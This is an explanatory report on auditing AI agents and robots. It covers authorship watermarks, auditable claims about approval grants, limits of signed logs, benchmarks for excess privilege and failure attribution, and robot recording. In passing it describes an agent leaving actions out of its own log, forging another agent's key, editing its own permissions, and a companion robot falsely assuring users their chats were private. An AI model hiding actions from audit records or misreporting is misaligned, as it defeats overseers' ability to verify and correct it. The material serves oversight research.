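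2. For every token in the surviving text, the auditor's program uses the keys to calculate how well it fits each agent's pattern. One token reveals almost nothing, so the program averages the scores over 64 tokens.
3. Tokens written by an agent score above zero on average with its own key and close to zero with the others. Where the best-fitting key changes, the program marks a boundary between authors.

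The average for agent a, over a window of w tokens that starts at position t, is

f(t, a) = (1/w) × Σ xⱼ(a), summed from j = t to t + w − 1,

where xⱼ(a) is the fit of token j with that agent's pattern.

The tracing method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly, only a modest improvement over two existing watermarking methods, which attributed about 74 to 84 percent correctly when adapted to give each agent its own key. The tracing method had a clearer lead in recovering the order in which agents had contributed.

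The much lower scores without agent identifiers, 21.5 to 24.5 percent, aren't directly comparable with the share of tokens attributed because they come from a different task. The researchers removed the agent names from transcripts of failed tasks, used tracing to recover which agent wrote what, and asked a small model which agent had caused the failure. Even with the names intact, the same model identified the right agent in only 33 to 54 percent of cases.

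Editing weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back, or replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text, lowered token accuracy by more than five points. In both tests, the program was given the start of each segment, which made its task easier. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders had little effect.

The method also depends on agents honestly applying their own keys. Nian, Cao and colleagues didn't test deliberate forgery, and an agent that obtained another's key might be able to write in that agent's name. As with a seal, a correct match doesn't show that the text is true. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues add that recovering authorship doesn't show whether an agent complied with a policy, and can't repair a tampered record. If the firm lost its logs, an auditor might be able to work out which agent wrote the sentence containing the client's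 bank details, but would still need the authorization server's records to find out whether anyone had approved sending it.

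## How is a verdict reached, and how often is it right?

People can disagree about what the authorization server's records prove. The document agent's firm says that "a person approves every external email". One auditor might accept a click in the chat window as approval, while another might require a grant. Either could also choose the standard after seeing which one the records meet. Zhao proposes that auditors prevent this by defining the claim's terms before they open any record. Scanners and model judges can help them search for evidence, but both make many mistakes.

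### Fixing the claim before reading the records

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim counts as auditable if it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for getting from those records to a verdict

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The firm's statement about external emails is more precise but still omits the policy version, period, record and writer. Zhao turns it into the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7.

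P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends the email. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's checksum. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. For example, it doesn't cover emails without attachments, although the agent could paste a client's bank details into the text of one. Anyone reading the verdict therefore also needs to read the exact claim.

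An auditor could settle the claim with three records. The operator supplies the agent's log, the firm's identity team exports the authorization server's log of grants, and the IT department exports the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The claim has to name each record's writer because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

Zhao adapts this method from accounting standards. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, practitioners check before accepting a job that suitable criteria exist and that they can obtain the necessary evidence. For the document agent, the policy supplies the criteria and the three logs supply the evidence.

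Another standard, ISA 315, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events really happened) from completeness (the record includes every event). Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's log in both directions tests both. Zhao borrows only this structure. A professional audit would also require deciding how large an error matters, how many items to sample, and whether the auditor is independent.

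### The three verdicts

A claim that every action in scope met a policy can receive one of three verdicts:

- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation by an action in scope. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported* means that there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and that each of those actions met the policy.
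- *Unresolved* covers everything else, and the auditor names the record that is missing. (Zhao's word for this is "undecidable".)

A claim can specify all four things and still be unresolved, for example because the firm has lost one of the records.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with five situations at the document agent's firm, using records invented for teaching.

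If the auditor has only the agent's configuration, the claim about March is unresolved, because a configuration contains no record of emails.

Next, the auditor obtains all three records of the 4 March email to the lawyer. The agent's log refers to a grant, the server's log shows that Alvarez approved it beforehand, and all three records show the same recipient and checksum. This email met P-7, but the claim remains unresolved until the auditor has matched every other March delivery with a grant.

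The email that the gateway delivered to the press address on 6 March changes the verdict. The agent's log has only the chat-window confirmation under Alvarez's account. The server's log is complete for the period when somebody could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering this email. The email therefore violated P-7, and the claim about March is contradicted.

The auditor can't conclude that Alvarez didn't want to send it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes a grant, which gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. P-7 requires a grant that a person has approved, and a click in the agent's own window doesn't create one.

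In the fourth situation, the agent's log entry for another email has neither a grant nor a shared identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor marks the email as unresolved rather than as a violation, and reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

In the last situation, the log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it contains only three outside emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but that contradicts the claim only if the agent sent it. If the gateway also recorded which program had connected to it, the auditor could find out who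 sent the email.

These rules could reward carelessness. A firm that expects a contradiction would be better off losing the server's log, since "unresolved" sounds less damaging. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing, but leaves the question open. A customer could address this by making the loss of a required record a breach of contract in itself.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

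Zhao proves several limits on what auditors can conclude, under these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
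- An approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

By the same-records lemma, if two worlds leave identical records but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "unresolved" in both. The verdict depends only on the records, so it is the same in both worlds, and either of the other two verdicts would be wrong in one of them.

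For example, the document agent might send two emails with valid grants and log both. Or it might also send a third email without a grant and leave that one out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell whether the claim is true.

Three corollaries follow from this lemma. By the coverage corollary, a sound rule can never return "supported" if the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records that the auditor reads. Even if the claim is true, there is another world with the same records and one more violation. The auditor is in this position when it has only the agent's log, or when it also has the gateway's log but the agent can send email by another route.

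The authorization corollary applies to policies that require a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. If the independent records don't show such an approval for an action, a sound rule can't return "supported", because the same records could exist even if nobody had given it. The recorded approval therefore has to include the arguments. If the server recorded only that Alvarez had approved an email to the lawyer, the agent could attach a different client's file and the record would be the same. If the grant contains the checksum of the file Alvarez approved, the file the gateway delivers has to match it.

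According to the integrity corollary, seals don't remove the coverage problem. If the agent doesn't record an action, its signed entries stay the same, so the signatures, the hash chain and even an outside checkpoint of those entries still verify. The hash chains on the falsified aider records also verified.

These corollaries give conditions that are necessary for support but not sufficient. The firm also has to show, for example, that no email can bypass the gateway.

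The assumptions also favor the firm by ruling out false records, although a real harness can record events that never happened. Allowing for this would make support even harder to establish, so the corollaries would still hold, but it could weaken a contradiction. For example, the auditor relies partly on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent the press email.

### One exception or every action

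Zhao also proves that one exception is enough to contradict the claim if the records show an action in scope and a complete grant log has no grant for it. This is because any sequence of events consistent with those records includes the violation.

Suppose the gateway's log shows that the agent sent 400 outside emails with attachments in March, and the auditor finds valid grants for 399. If the server's log is complete and contains no grant for the remaining email, the claim that every such email had a valid grant is contradicted, even though 99.75 percent of them did. If the server lost its log for the relevant hour, the claim is unresolved. To support the claim, the auditor needs 400 valid grants and evidence that no email avoided the gateway.

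A firm that finds this too strict can make a weaker claim, for example that at least 95 percent of the emails had a valid grant, and support it with a random sample. If the auditor checks 60 emails and finds no violation, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5 percent on the share that violated the policy. The sample has to come from the gateway's log, because a sample from the agent's log would miss any email the agent left out.

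### What the records leave out of reach

Zhao applies the method to six claims that firms commonly make. In each case, some question remains that the evidence can't answer.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Versions of the model, tools and controls in the run records, matched with those in force | Whether documentation of the model also covers the system's controls |
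| "Every external action is logged" | Matching in both directions with an independent record that every action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
| "A person approves every external transmission" | A grant that a person approved, valid at the time, for each action and its arguments | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force, applied to the records for the two claims above | Rules that depend on meaning |
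| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus an independent record | Whether the log is really tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" | The exact version tested, a repeat run, and a comparison with a trivial method on each data source | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

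Zhao's example of a rule that depends on meaning is "discloses no identifying information". If the document agent writes about "the brother of the firm's largest client", two careful reviewers with a complete log might disagree about whether this identifies somebody. The firm could replace the rule with a ban on sending account numbers, which a program can check, but the verdict would not cover the mention of the client's brother.

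Records also can't show what a person understood. The server's records can show that Alvarez approved a specific recipient and file, but not that Alvarez read the file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests that reviewers ask whether the approval step lets a non-expert understand what authority they are lending. A firm could test this by showing the approval screen to other employees and questioning them. The test would show whether the screen is confusing, but not what Alvarez understood on 4 March.

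*Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on Zhao's result, cites Brömme's proposal to give each claim about an agent a limitation that states what the claim doesn't establish. For the press email, the limitation would be that the finding doesn't establish what Alvarez intended.

Nobody yet knows how often auditors reach the right verdict with Zhao's method, because Zhao hasn't tested it. The paper proposes a test that would start with complete records containing known violations. The testers would then delete fields or whole records, or shorten a log and sign it again. They would time each check and count how often auditors gave the correct verdict, how often auditors correctly answered "unresolved", and how often auditors reported a violation that the records didn't prove.

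### How well scanners find excess privilege

CatchBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures accuracy on tasks narrower than deciding whether an agent complied with a policy. It contains 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The main tasks are to find capabilities an agent doesn't need, identify the step that made a run fail, and predict whether a run failed.

The score for excess capabilities is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a method's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults it catches.

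F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect method has an F1 score of 1. The benchmark's configurations declare 6,734 capabilities, of which 2,893, or 43 percent, are excess according to its answer key. A method that flags every capability catches all the excess ones, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.43. This gives it an F1 of 0.601, even though it doesn't help the auditor identify which capabilities are excess.

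Rules based on the best-known security guidance for agents don't do much better. Zhao and colleagues combined five keyword rules drawn from public security standards and got a precision of 0.511, a recall of 0.910 and an F1 of 0.654. That amounts to roughly 5,150 alarms, about 2,520 of them false, and about 260 missed excess capabilities. On the 1,182 configurations that both judged, a model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.695 and the combined rules scored 0.648.

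The overall scores hide large differences between the six sources of configurations:

| Source | Excess capabilities | F1, flagging everything | F1, combined rules | F1, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents built with CrewAI, from public code | 24% | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| Workflow templates from n8n, an automation tool | 8% | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP servers | 49% | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
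| InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions | 60% | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| Runs of SWE-agent | 40% | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| Cases the researchers wrote | 62% | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

The high scores on InjecAgent may reflect how the researchers built the data rather than how well a method recognizes excess privilege. The program that collected the configurations always listed the attacker's tools after the one the user needed, so their position alone identifies them. The rule that keeps the first capability and flags the rest gets an F1 of 1.000 on InjecAgent, compared with 0.446 on the CrewAI agents and 0.106 on the n8n templates.

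For SWE-agent, the answer key treats a capability as excess if the agent didn't use it in one particular run, although another run might need it. No method clearly beat flagging every capability on SWE-agent. Among the MCP servers, one server accounts for 622 of about 3,000 capabilities. The best method beats flagging every capability by 0.008 with that server included and by 0.104 without it.

The CrewAI and n8n results are the most informative, since the methods' advantage there survived the researchers' checks for such flaws. But two language models produced those answer keys, and they agreed only moderately with each other. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 for both sources.)

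### When the judge is a model

A model judge can also look better than it is if it helped write the answer key. On 656 configurations, the two models that had produced the key scored 0.824 and 0.955, while Llama-3.3-70B, which had not, scored 0.703. Part of the gap arises because a capability counted as excess only if both models had flagged it, so neither could miss one.

The software around a judge can also distort its score. An earlier version of CatchBench gave Llama-3.3-70B only 0.659, no better than the combined rules. The program that read the model's replies required exact capability names, so it discarded five replies with small spelling differences and recorded that the judge had found nothing in those configurations. One of the five was for the MCP server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them excess. CatchBench now leaves unreadable replies out of a method's score and reports how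 many configurations the method covered.

### Finding the step that went wrong

For this task, CatchBench uses 126 failed runs from Who&When, a collection in which people have marked the step with the decisive mistake. Eleven model judges each read the runs and tried to identify that step. The best, GPT-5.5, was right in 57 runs, a score of 0.452, but its lead over the next three models was too small to rank the four reliably. Random guessing scored 0.119, and the weakest judge scored 0.127.

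Newer models did little better. In runs outside the scored comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 0.452 and 0.500. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 got the same overall score but named different steps in 9 of the 126 cases, so an auditor who repeats a run may get a different answer for the same case.

The benchmark showed the judges only the first 1,500 characters of each step. This shortened at least one step in 108 of the 126 runs, so some of the judges' errors may be due to missing text. The judges are more useful for making a shortlist than for picking out a single step. In the reported runs, Astra and Opus 5 ranked the right step among their top three in 76 to 79 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for a method that looked only at each step's position.

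Here too, answer keys can follow patterns that make shortcuts possible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines three other benchmarks for identifying which step or agent caused a failure. In one set of 311 runs, researchers had inserted an error into each run, and in all but one, the step with the error was also the last step with any reasoning text from the agent. Picking the last step with reasoning text was therefore right 99.7 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no special training for the task, were right in 56 to 59 percent of runs.

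Xu and Gao then trained two small models on the benchmark's own answers. The models scored almost 100 percent, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning text after the error. The two untrained judges given the same text lost at most 9 points. A firm that chose its auditing tool by the original scores would have picked one of the trained models, whose scores fell most when the text was added.

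Results can also differ between inserted failures and those that agents make on their own. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier that read only one turn at a time were each right in 50.3 percent of cases. On the failures that agents made on their own, GPT-4.1 was right in 54.5 percent and the classifier in 20 percent. The task in the third benchmark is to identify which agents in a group were at fault. Blaming all of them gave an F1 of 49.2 percent, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0 percent, but identified exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for GPT-4.1.

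### Predicting whether a run failed

CatchBench also tests whether a method can detect a failed run from its trace without seeing the outcome. The score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The results depend heavily on the kind of work. On 376 coding runs from the SWE-Gym collection, the best method that gave stable results scored 0.828. On 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench, no method scored above 0.665.

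Even the coding result may depend little on understanding the agent's behaviour. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and a flexible model given only a run's size scored about 0.82. Adding information about how the steps depended on one another did not measurably improve that score, though it raised the score on tau-bench by about 0.045.

The benchmark also measures how early a failure can be detected. With only the first quarter of each trace, the best method scored 0.813 on the coding runs and 0.642 on the customer-service runs. But nobody can tell when a run is a quarter done while the agent is still working, so these scores don't show how long a real monitor would have to wait before raising a useful alarm.

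### Deciding what people should check

At two minutes each, the combined rules' 5,150 or so alarms would also take a reviewer about 170 hours to check, and nearly half of that time would go to false alarms. The n8n templates would be especially tedious to review in full, because only about one capability in twelve is excess.

Zhao warns that asking a person to approve every action separately may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it. Zhao proposes instead that the person approve a limited batch through the authorization server, which leaves a grant that an auditor can check. But Alvarez could approve a batch of thirty files with one click without reading any of them, and the records would support the claim just as well as if Alvarez had read them.

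*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of requests. The software lets scientists use agents to run computing workflows. In its "approve" mode, an agent can read files and logs and edit the user's project folders without asking, but it needs confirmation to submit a workflow or write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The developers added the last restriction because an agent that could edit its own settings might change its permissions.

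People can also check the model judges. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used two of them to re-examine 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Each judge decided whether the agent had really failed, the grader had made a mistake, the task was broken, or the evidence was insufficient. Two groups of people labelled the same review set without seeing the models' answers or each other's.

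An auditor of the document agent could likewise have a model read every log and a person check a random sample. The sample should include runs in which the model flagged nothing, because checking only the runs it flagged would never reveal a violation it had missed. If the model flags an email, the auditor still needs the gateway's and the server's records to reach a verdict.

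## How is a robot audited?

An auditor of an embodied system, meaning an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world, needs records of the system's body and surroundings as well as its commands. This is because a robot can carry out the same command twice, moving a box the first time and injuring somebody the second. The effects of the document agent's commands vary less, since emailing a given file to a given address has much the same effect each time.

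Older industrial robots repeated one programmed movement inside a shielded cell and stopped if a part was out of place, according to the law firm CMS's *Physical AI* (2026). A robot that runs on a learned model is less predictable because it chooses its movements from what it senses, often with people in the room. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, urged researchers to audit such robots but only outlined how.

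Suppose the firm with the document agent also buys a wheeled robot with one arm, to carry boxes of files from its archive to its offices. The four questions still apply:

| Question | What the auditor examines | What a test of deliveries could miss |
|---|---|---|
| What can it reach and change? | Sensors, network links, and the places, speeds and forces the robot is capable of | The arm can reach across an occupied desk |
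| What did it do? | Commands, measured motion and safety stops | A box brushed somebody's shoulder on the way |
| What does it keep? | Maps, video and sound | The maker's server holds a plan of the whole office |
| Is its account true? | Its explanation of a movement, compared with recordings | It said it stopped for a person, but a reflection had set off its scanner |

### How far a body's scope extends

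The auditor can start with the limits set by the hardware and the safety settings. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists motion, impact force and workspace boundaries among the things a robot's safety system has to limit. It also mentions a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, alleged that its robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Testing only how well such a robot does its work could leave this danger undetected.

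The auditor needs more than a speed limit to work out how much room people need. Suppose the archive robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and, if it slows at a steady rate, 0.15 metres while braking. The two need at least 0.89 metres between them, before any allowance for sensor error.

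Suppose the robot receives the same command but carries a load that doubles its total mass. If the brakes supply the same force, braking takes 0.6 seconds and the stopping distance rises to 1.52 metres. A wet floor or a ramp could also lengthen the stop, and a person in a wheelchair may be less able to get out of the way.

In the inventory, the auditor therefore has to list the effect of "carry this box to room 12" together with its conditions, such as a load of up to 5 kilograms, a dry and level floor, and nobody closer than a stated distance. The effect of the document agent's permission to write to the shared folder also depended on a condition, the sync job. But people move around far more often than anyone edits a sync job, so the robot has to check some of these conditions continuously. Yang and colleagues point out that a slower reaction requires more separation, which can mean slower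 work or more floor space. The auditor has a reason to measure the reaction time, because an operator benefits from assuming it is short.

Earlier test results may also no longer apply after a change, so somebody has to check whether their assumptions still hold. Yang and colleagues would have an operator assess changes such as new software or hardware, recalibration, alterations to the site, and different people being exposed to the robot. For example, tests of the archive robot among office staff would provide little evidence about an open day with children.

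The inventory also has to cover every network link. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) examined a robot lawnmower, the Hookii Neomow, which sent its location without encryption and had a cellular connection that its owner couldn't switch off through any documented setting. An auditor who monitored only the owner's Wi-Fi would miss whatever the mower sent over that connection. Flaws in a link can also let outsiders in. According to Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* (2026), flaws in the Unitree G1 humanoid's wireless link gave outsiders control of the computer that runs its motors and cameras. The robot's maker has released initial updates.

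### Data leaving a humanoid robot

An earlier technical audit, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), also examined the G1. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the robot security company Alias Robotics, took a G1 apart to identify its components, studied its files and programs, and observed its network connections while it ran. The robot encrypts what it sends, so Mayoral-Vilches captured the messages inside the robot just before encryption.

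Two of the robot's programs connected to outside servers within five seconds of start-up and stayed connected. One sent reports on the robot's state and was set to do so every 300 seconds, and the other managed software updates. A sample report contains battery voltages, the robot's tilt, joint positions and temperatures, running services, and processor and memory use. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice, request for consent or way to opt out. If somebody stopped one of the programs, the robot restarted it.

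Testing the robot's behaviour would not have revealed any of this, because the G1 can walk and wave equally well whether or not it is reporting to a server.

The evidence that the robot sent sound and images is weaker. According to the study's summary, the connections also carried audio, visual and spatial data. But the captured messages, as the study describes them, contain only the state of the machine. Inside the robot, the audit found more than 40 data streams, including microphone sound, video and laser maps, as well as software that could stream video to the cloud. The robot may therefore have been able to send much more than the captured messages contain.

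The volume of traffic supports the narrower reading. The robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second, which is far too little for video. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, but that is about 400 times as high and can't be the average for those ten minutes. Reports sent every 300 seconds would account for less than a tenth of the bytes, so an auditor would want to know what the rest contained. A ten-minute count for one server can't rule out video sent by another route or on another day.

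Unitree disputes the allegations, saying its robots are offline by default and send a minimum of technical data to secure servers in Singapore, according to Gameblog's *Le robot humanoïde de Nvidia pourrait envoyer vos données en Chine* (2026). The robot in the study connected at start-up, which contradicts "offline by default" unless Unitree meant other models or later software. Unitree's description of the data as technical fits the captured messages better than the study's own summary does. The study places the servers in China, not Singapore. Another auditor could test Unitree's claims by capturing traffic from a current robot over every link for several days.

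For four-legged robots, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) recommends recording the normal traffic for each gait, type of terrain and method of remote control. An auditor can then look for outgoing data that doesn't match these records. A 2026 survey of robots that run on large AI models, also titled *SoK*, reports that the size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal a household's routines or an industrial robot's movements. An eavesdropper might therefore be able to tell when the office is empty, even if the archive robot's messages are encrypted.

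### What a robot keeps, and what it says about itself

The methods for auditing an agent's memory also work for maps and video, but a robot records people who never chose to use it, such as visitors and neighbours. The Neomow had stored more than 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) describes a pilot audit of the vision software in GARMI, a care robot that collects patients' facial expressions, gestures and body positions. The project's researchers had analysed the design's ethics in depth but kept too few records of data and models for anyone to audit the whole system.

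Stored data can also contradict what a robot tells its owner. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* (2026) reports on a small companion robot that relies on its maker's servers to process speech. When the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal asked whether conversations were confidential, the robot said they were. He found about 8.3 million of them stored as readable text in a database in Beijing. The system also analysed conversations every night to build household profiles, including names, ages and addresses.

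The assurance was false, though the model may have had no information about where the conversations went. Azdoufal could also switch the robot to another model and rewrite its instructions without any sign an owner would notice. An auditor who examined only the physical robot would miss the part of the system that produces its answers.

Explanations of movements need a different check. Suppose the archive robot stops in a corridor and says, "I stopped because someone stepped in front of me." The auditor checks the camera's video, the safety scanner's readings and the measured wheel speed at the time of the stop. If the camera had a clear view of the whole area and nobody was there, the records contradict the explanation. If a box blocked the view, the claim is unresolved.

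The program that talks may also be separate from the one that moves the robot. A safety controller might stop the robot while a language model announces the stop. Unless the language model receives the controller's log, its explanation is a guess, even if it is correct.

An auditor can test the stated reason by running the robot along the corridor with and without a dummy in its path. This takes more repeats than an intervention test on the document agent, because nobody can restore the battery, the floor and the robot's position to exactly the same state between runs. A simulator can restore the same state each time, but the real robot may behave differently from the simulated one.

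### Robots that clean hospital ventilation

*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) presents an audit framework for robots that clean ventilation systems in European hospitals. The robots use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The framework turns legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release into criteria that an auditor can check from development through to use. It also has to account for the EU's Machinery Regulation and rules specific to the setting.

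Much of the evidence for such an audit may come from simulation. Suppose a developer reports 10,000 simulated cleanings in which the robot never got stuck. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the rate of getting stuck, but only for simulated ducts. If the robot has completed 60 real cleanings at the hospital without getting stuck, the bound for the hospital's own ducts is about 5 percent. The simulated runs can lower that figure only if somebody has shown that the simulator reproduces the dust, bends and worn joints of the real system.

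The learned control program, which researchers call a policy, is also hard to inspect because it turns sensor readings into movements without following a written rule that an auditor could compare with the law. The auditor has to test it in chosen situations and separately examine whatever limits the robot's speed or force.

Responsibility for the robots is also divided. If a robot damages a duct, the cause might be how the developer trained it, a brush that another company fitted, or an outdated plan from the hospital. Each party may hold only part of the evidence, so an auditor needs to establish beforehand who must keep which records.

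Lucaj and colleagues conclude that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when it started early. They found existing methods insufficient because most were designed for software and for models that learn from labelled examples, and because success in simulation doesn't guarantee safety in a building. Their work covers one use case. It shows that auditors can derive criteria for such a robot from the Act, but it doesn't show whether two auditors using the same criteria would reach the same verdict.

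The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A robot's classification can also be unclear. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) claims that the Act treats autonomous systems in physical environments as high-risk, but *ARC* (2026) points out that working near people or in healthcare doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. For surgical robots, Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026) suggests that AI for arm movement or force limits may fall under the machinery rules. An auditor has to settle these questions before choosing the audit criteria.

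### From the ethical black box to the car's recorder

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), it would record all relevant data, including the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the component that handles its ethical reasoning. An investigator could then discover why the robot had made a wrong decision.

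Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Their recorder, which can be a device or software, securely stores the robot's control decisions and data from its sensors and actuators (the parts that move it). They intended it for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

Whether investigators can learn exactly why a robot erred depends on how it makes decisions. If the governor applies written rules, its recorded states can show which rule it applied. A policy like the ventilation robots' also has internal states, but they are long lists of numbers that don't explain its decisions. The recorder would still help investigators establish what the robot sensed and did.

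Cars already have simpler recorders. In the United States, the long-standing rules for event data recorders call for speed, braking and accelerator data from the five seconds before a crash, with two readings per second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 7 metres between readings. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule that increases this to 20 seconds of data with ten readings per second, or one about every 1.4 metres at that speed.

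A driverless car has to record more, because an investigator also has to know who or what was driving. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a second recorder. It logs events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre, each with the time and the software version. Together, the recorders can show how fast the car was going and whether the system was in control, but not what its cameras detected.

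### Recording one movement

For an investigation of the archive robot, the firm would need several records of the same moment. Suppose the arm bumps a person's hand while moving a box:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensor input | Camera image at 14:20:03.100, with a hand partly hidden behind the box |
| Version and settings | Arm model 3.2, with the camera last calibrated on 2 June |
| Command | At 14:20:03.180, move 40 centimetres right at 0.50 metres per second |
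| Safety override | At 14:20:03.190, reduce the speed to 0.25 metres per second because a person is near |
| Actual motion | 0.31 metres per second, ending on contact after 22 centimetres |
| Time | All clocks agree to within 2 milliseconds |

The arm moved more slowly than the model had commanded but faster than the safety controller had allowed. The auditor needs the record of the override to know that the arm exceeded a limit, and might conclude that the override had worked if the arm's motion hadn't been measured. The image shows that the hand was partly visible 80 milliseconds before the command, but if the clocks could differ by 100 milliseconds, the auditor couldn't be sure that the image came first.

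Yang and colleagues also recommend recording the firmware, safety controller and hardware in use, whether the robot was in a fallback mode, and whether a person intervened. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* proposes recording every decision to allow an action, along with policy outcomes, events from the monitoring software and recovery attempts. These records matter most when the robot didn't move, because a blocked command doesn't appear in the motion data.

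### What selective recording loses

Motion data take up little space. A robot with 30 joints that records 500 readings per second from each, at 8 bytes per reading, produces

30 × 500 × 8 = 120,000 bytes per second,

or 432 megabytes an hour. An uncompressed colour camera with 1280 × 720 pixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 30 images per second produces

1280 × 720 × 3 × 30 = 82,944,000 bytes per second,

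or about 299 gigabytes an hour, roughly 690 times as much. In an eight-hour shift, the joints would fill 3.5 gigabytes and the camera 2.4 terabytes.

Compressing the video to 4 megabits per second makes it manageable, at 1.8 gigabytes per hour. But compression discards detail, so if the robot's model worked from the original images, it might respond differently when an auditor replays the compressed ones.

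The firm could instead save uncompressed video only from 30 seconds before each emergency stop to 30 seconds after it. Each clip would take up about 5 gigabytes, so ten stops in a shift would need about 50 gigabytes instead of 2.4 terabytes. But the clip wouldn't show somebody knocking the camera out of line five minutes before a stop. The auditor would also have no video of ordinary deliveries for comparison.

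A worse problem is that the trigger for saving video depends on the safety system. If the robot fails to detect a person and brushes past them without stopping, it saves no video of the failure the auditor most needs to see. The firm could add independent triggers, such as a sudden force on a joint or a button for staff, and save some clips at random. Yang and colleagues recommend capturing near misses as well as emergency stops. They warn that systematically failing to report interventions biases the evidence about the whole deployment.

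Recording the joints less often also loses information. A contact lasting 20 milliseconds produces ten readings at 500 readings per second, but at ten per second there is only a one in five chance that any reading falls within it. Averaging can also hide a brief contact, since a push of 200 newtons for 20 milliseconds raises a one-second average by only 4 newtons. Joint data take up so little storage that the firm has little reason to thin them out, and it could record only the video selectively.

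### Holding a recording and disclosing it

Even a complete recording may not reach the people who need it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Yang and colleagues describe how the taxi's perception software misclassified the situation and its planning software made it pull over instead of staying where it was.

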